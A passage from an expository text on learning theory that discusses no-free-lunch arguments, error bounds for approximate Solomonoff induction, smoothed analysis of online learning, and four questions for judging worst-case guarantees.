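With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 training examples, the normal method, which picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, has an expected error within about 6 percentage points of the best classifier's. The opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst classifier's. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time and the worst 90%, the normal method has an expected error of at most 16%, and the opposite method at least 84%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that nobody has stated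 conditions under which the opposite method provably does better with the same model.

Wolpert thinks his theorems apply to such bounds too. The bounds hold the truth fixed and average over possible data, while a real user knows the data but not the truth. They also count errors on cases already in the training data. He argues that we still need a distribution over possible truths to derive the expected error on new cases from these bounds.

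The two positions differ less than they seem to. If a coin toss decides every label, the bound remains true, but even the best classifier will be wrong about half the time on new cases, and so will the opposite method's choice. The bound guarantees a low error only if the model contains a good classifier. Similarly, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a method can be justified relative to its model, but that no model is justified absolutely. Hedge's regret bound has the same limit, with the experts as the model.

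### When the worst case is rare

A worst-case bound is tight if some environment comes close to reaching it. A tight bound can still be a poor guide to what usually happens. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that an approximate predictor can do almost as well as the ideal one on average but far worse in rare environments.

Their ideal predictor is a mixture that gives each possible environment μ a weight w. Its total squared error over an unlimited number of predictions in μ is at most ln(1/w). Real learners only approximate such a mixture. Li and Teng consider an approximation whose total expected loss, averaged over environments according to their weights, is at most η bits above the ideal predictor's. They prove that its error in μ can still exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount of order η/w, and that no larger order is possible.

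The lower bound relies on a history that is rare under the mixture but certain in one environment:

- Let μ be an environment that always outputs the same sequence, and take an initial part of that sequence which has probability q under the mixture.
- Copy the ideal predictor, but replace its next N predictions along the sequence with "50% for each bit".
- Under the mixture, each replacement matters with probability at most q and costs at most one bit of loss. The total cost is at most qN, so we can afford N = η/q replacements.
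- In μ, the history always occurs. Each replaced prediction gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 instead of 1, for a squared error of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2.

Suppose η is 0.01 bits, and both q and w are one in a million. The approximation can then make 10,000 bad predictions, so its error in μ is at least 5,000, while the ideal predictor's is at most 14. But μ has so little weight that this adds only 0.005 to the average error over all environments. Li and Teng prove that the average excess is at most η ln 2, which is about 0.007 here.

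They also cover the cases in between. Suppose the weights on a predictor's environments differ from those in training, but no weight has grown by more than a factor of C. For η = 0.01, the table shows their bound on the average excess error compared with the ideal predictor for the new weights.

| C | Bound on the average excess error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 7,600 |

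The top row is the average case. In the bottom row, all the weight can move to an environment that originally had one millionth of it.

Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and still fail on rare tasks. The theorem shows that the two are compatible, but not that trained models fail in this way. The proof places the approximation's errors where they do the most damage in μ, whereas ordinary training might spread them more evenly.

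### Smoothed analysis

Before this work on prediction, Shang-Hua Teng and Daniel Spielman introduced smoothed analysis, a compromise between average-case and worst-case analysis in which an adversary chooses the input and random noise then changes it slightly. They were motivated partly by the simplex method for solving linear optimization problems, which is fast in practice but takes exponentially long on some contrived inputs. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) point out in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that anyone who took worst-case analysis literally would avoid the simplex method.

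Haghtalab and colleagues apply the idea to online learning. In one problem, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and guesses whether it lies above an unknown threshold. An unrestricted adversary starts with 0.5 and declares the guess wrong. If the agent guessed "above", the threshold must be higher than 0.5, so the adversary presents 0.75 next, and so on. A deterministic agent is wrong every time, and an agent that tosses a coin is still wrong about half the time, even though some threshold fits all the answers.

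A smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution for each number, and the number is then drawn at random. The distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution, so the adversary can't place its numbers so precisely. With σ = 0.01, the probability that a number falls in any given interval is at most 100 times the interval's length. After 20 halvings, the thresholds that fit all the answers lie in an interval about one millionth long. The adversary needs the next number to fall inside that interval, and the probability of this is at most about 1 in 10,000.

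Ignoring logarithmic factors in T, the best regret that an agent can guarantee against such an adversary grows as

√(T d ln(1/σ)).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For thresholds d is 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers as above it and the larger as below it. Reducing σ from 0.01 to one in a million raises this bound by a factor of only about 1.7, so even a little randomness helps a great deal.

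The adversary may also adapt to everything that has happened so far. Haghtalab and colleagues deal with this by showing that the adversary's T numbers almost certainly all belong to a larger collection of about T/σ independent, uniformly random numbers, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The adversary can therefore place only a few numbers in a dangerous region if only a few members of the collection fall there.

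An algorithm that performs badly in the worst case can perform well when its inputs are smoothed, meaning randomly perturbed. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) mentions a greedy algorithm whose regret can grow linearly in the worst case but grows sublinearly on smoothed inputs.

But smoothing helps only if the adversary needs precision. In the original guessing game, suppose chance flips each of the adversary's bits with probability 1%. A deterministic predictor will still be wrong in about 990 of 1,000 rounds, because the adversary only has to output the opposite bit. The threshold result has the same limit, since it restricts the numbers but lets the adversary choose the answers freely. Smoothing also requires a sensible definition of a small disturbance, which is easy to give for measurements but less obvious for a contract or a computer program.

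### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any worst-case result:

- **What are we comparing the agent with?** All predictors have the same average in the three-bit game, but their largest regrets differ.
- **What does the adversary know?** A nemesis may need the agent's code, or it may be a simple pattern that anything could produce.
- **Is the real environment plausibly in the class?** If the class is too narrow, the guarantee may not apply. If it is very wide, the worst case may be an environment that the agent will almost certainly never meet.
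- **Is the bound better than a trivial policy's?** A guarantee that a coin toss or a constant guess also provides is no reason to use anything more complicated.

The table applies them to three results from earlier sections. The maximin example is the choice between arm A, which succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B, which succeeds with probability 0.5.

| Question | Every deterministic predictor has a sequence on which it is always wrong | Hedge, with two constant experts and 1,000 rounds, has an expected regret of at most 18.6 | Maximin picks arm B and guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5 |
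|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The better constant guess, which is wrong at most half the time | The better constant guess | The best payoff that any choice of arm can guarantee |
| Adversary's knowledge | The whole policy | The policy and past guesses, but not the current coin toss | The whole policy |
| Is the real environment plausibly in the class? | Yes, but it may be nothing like the nemesis | Yes, unless the environment can see the current toss | Only if the stated probabilities are right |
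| Better than a trivial policy? | No, a fair coin avoids this failure | Only if the better expert makes fewer than about 481 mistakes | Slightly, since picking an arm by coin toss guarantees 0.45 |

The impossibility result gives people a reason to randomize if an opponent can predict them, but no reason to prefer one deterministic predictor to another. The maximin guarantee depends most on the class of environments, because a class that is wider than necessary can lower the payoff the agent can guarantee. To that extent, the complaint that maximin is too pessimistic is reasonable.

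A result can also do well on three of the questions and fail the fourth. One example is the guarantee of calibration on every sequence of weather, which even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can provide.
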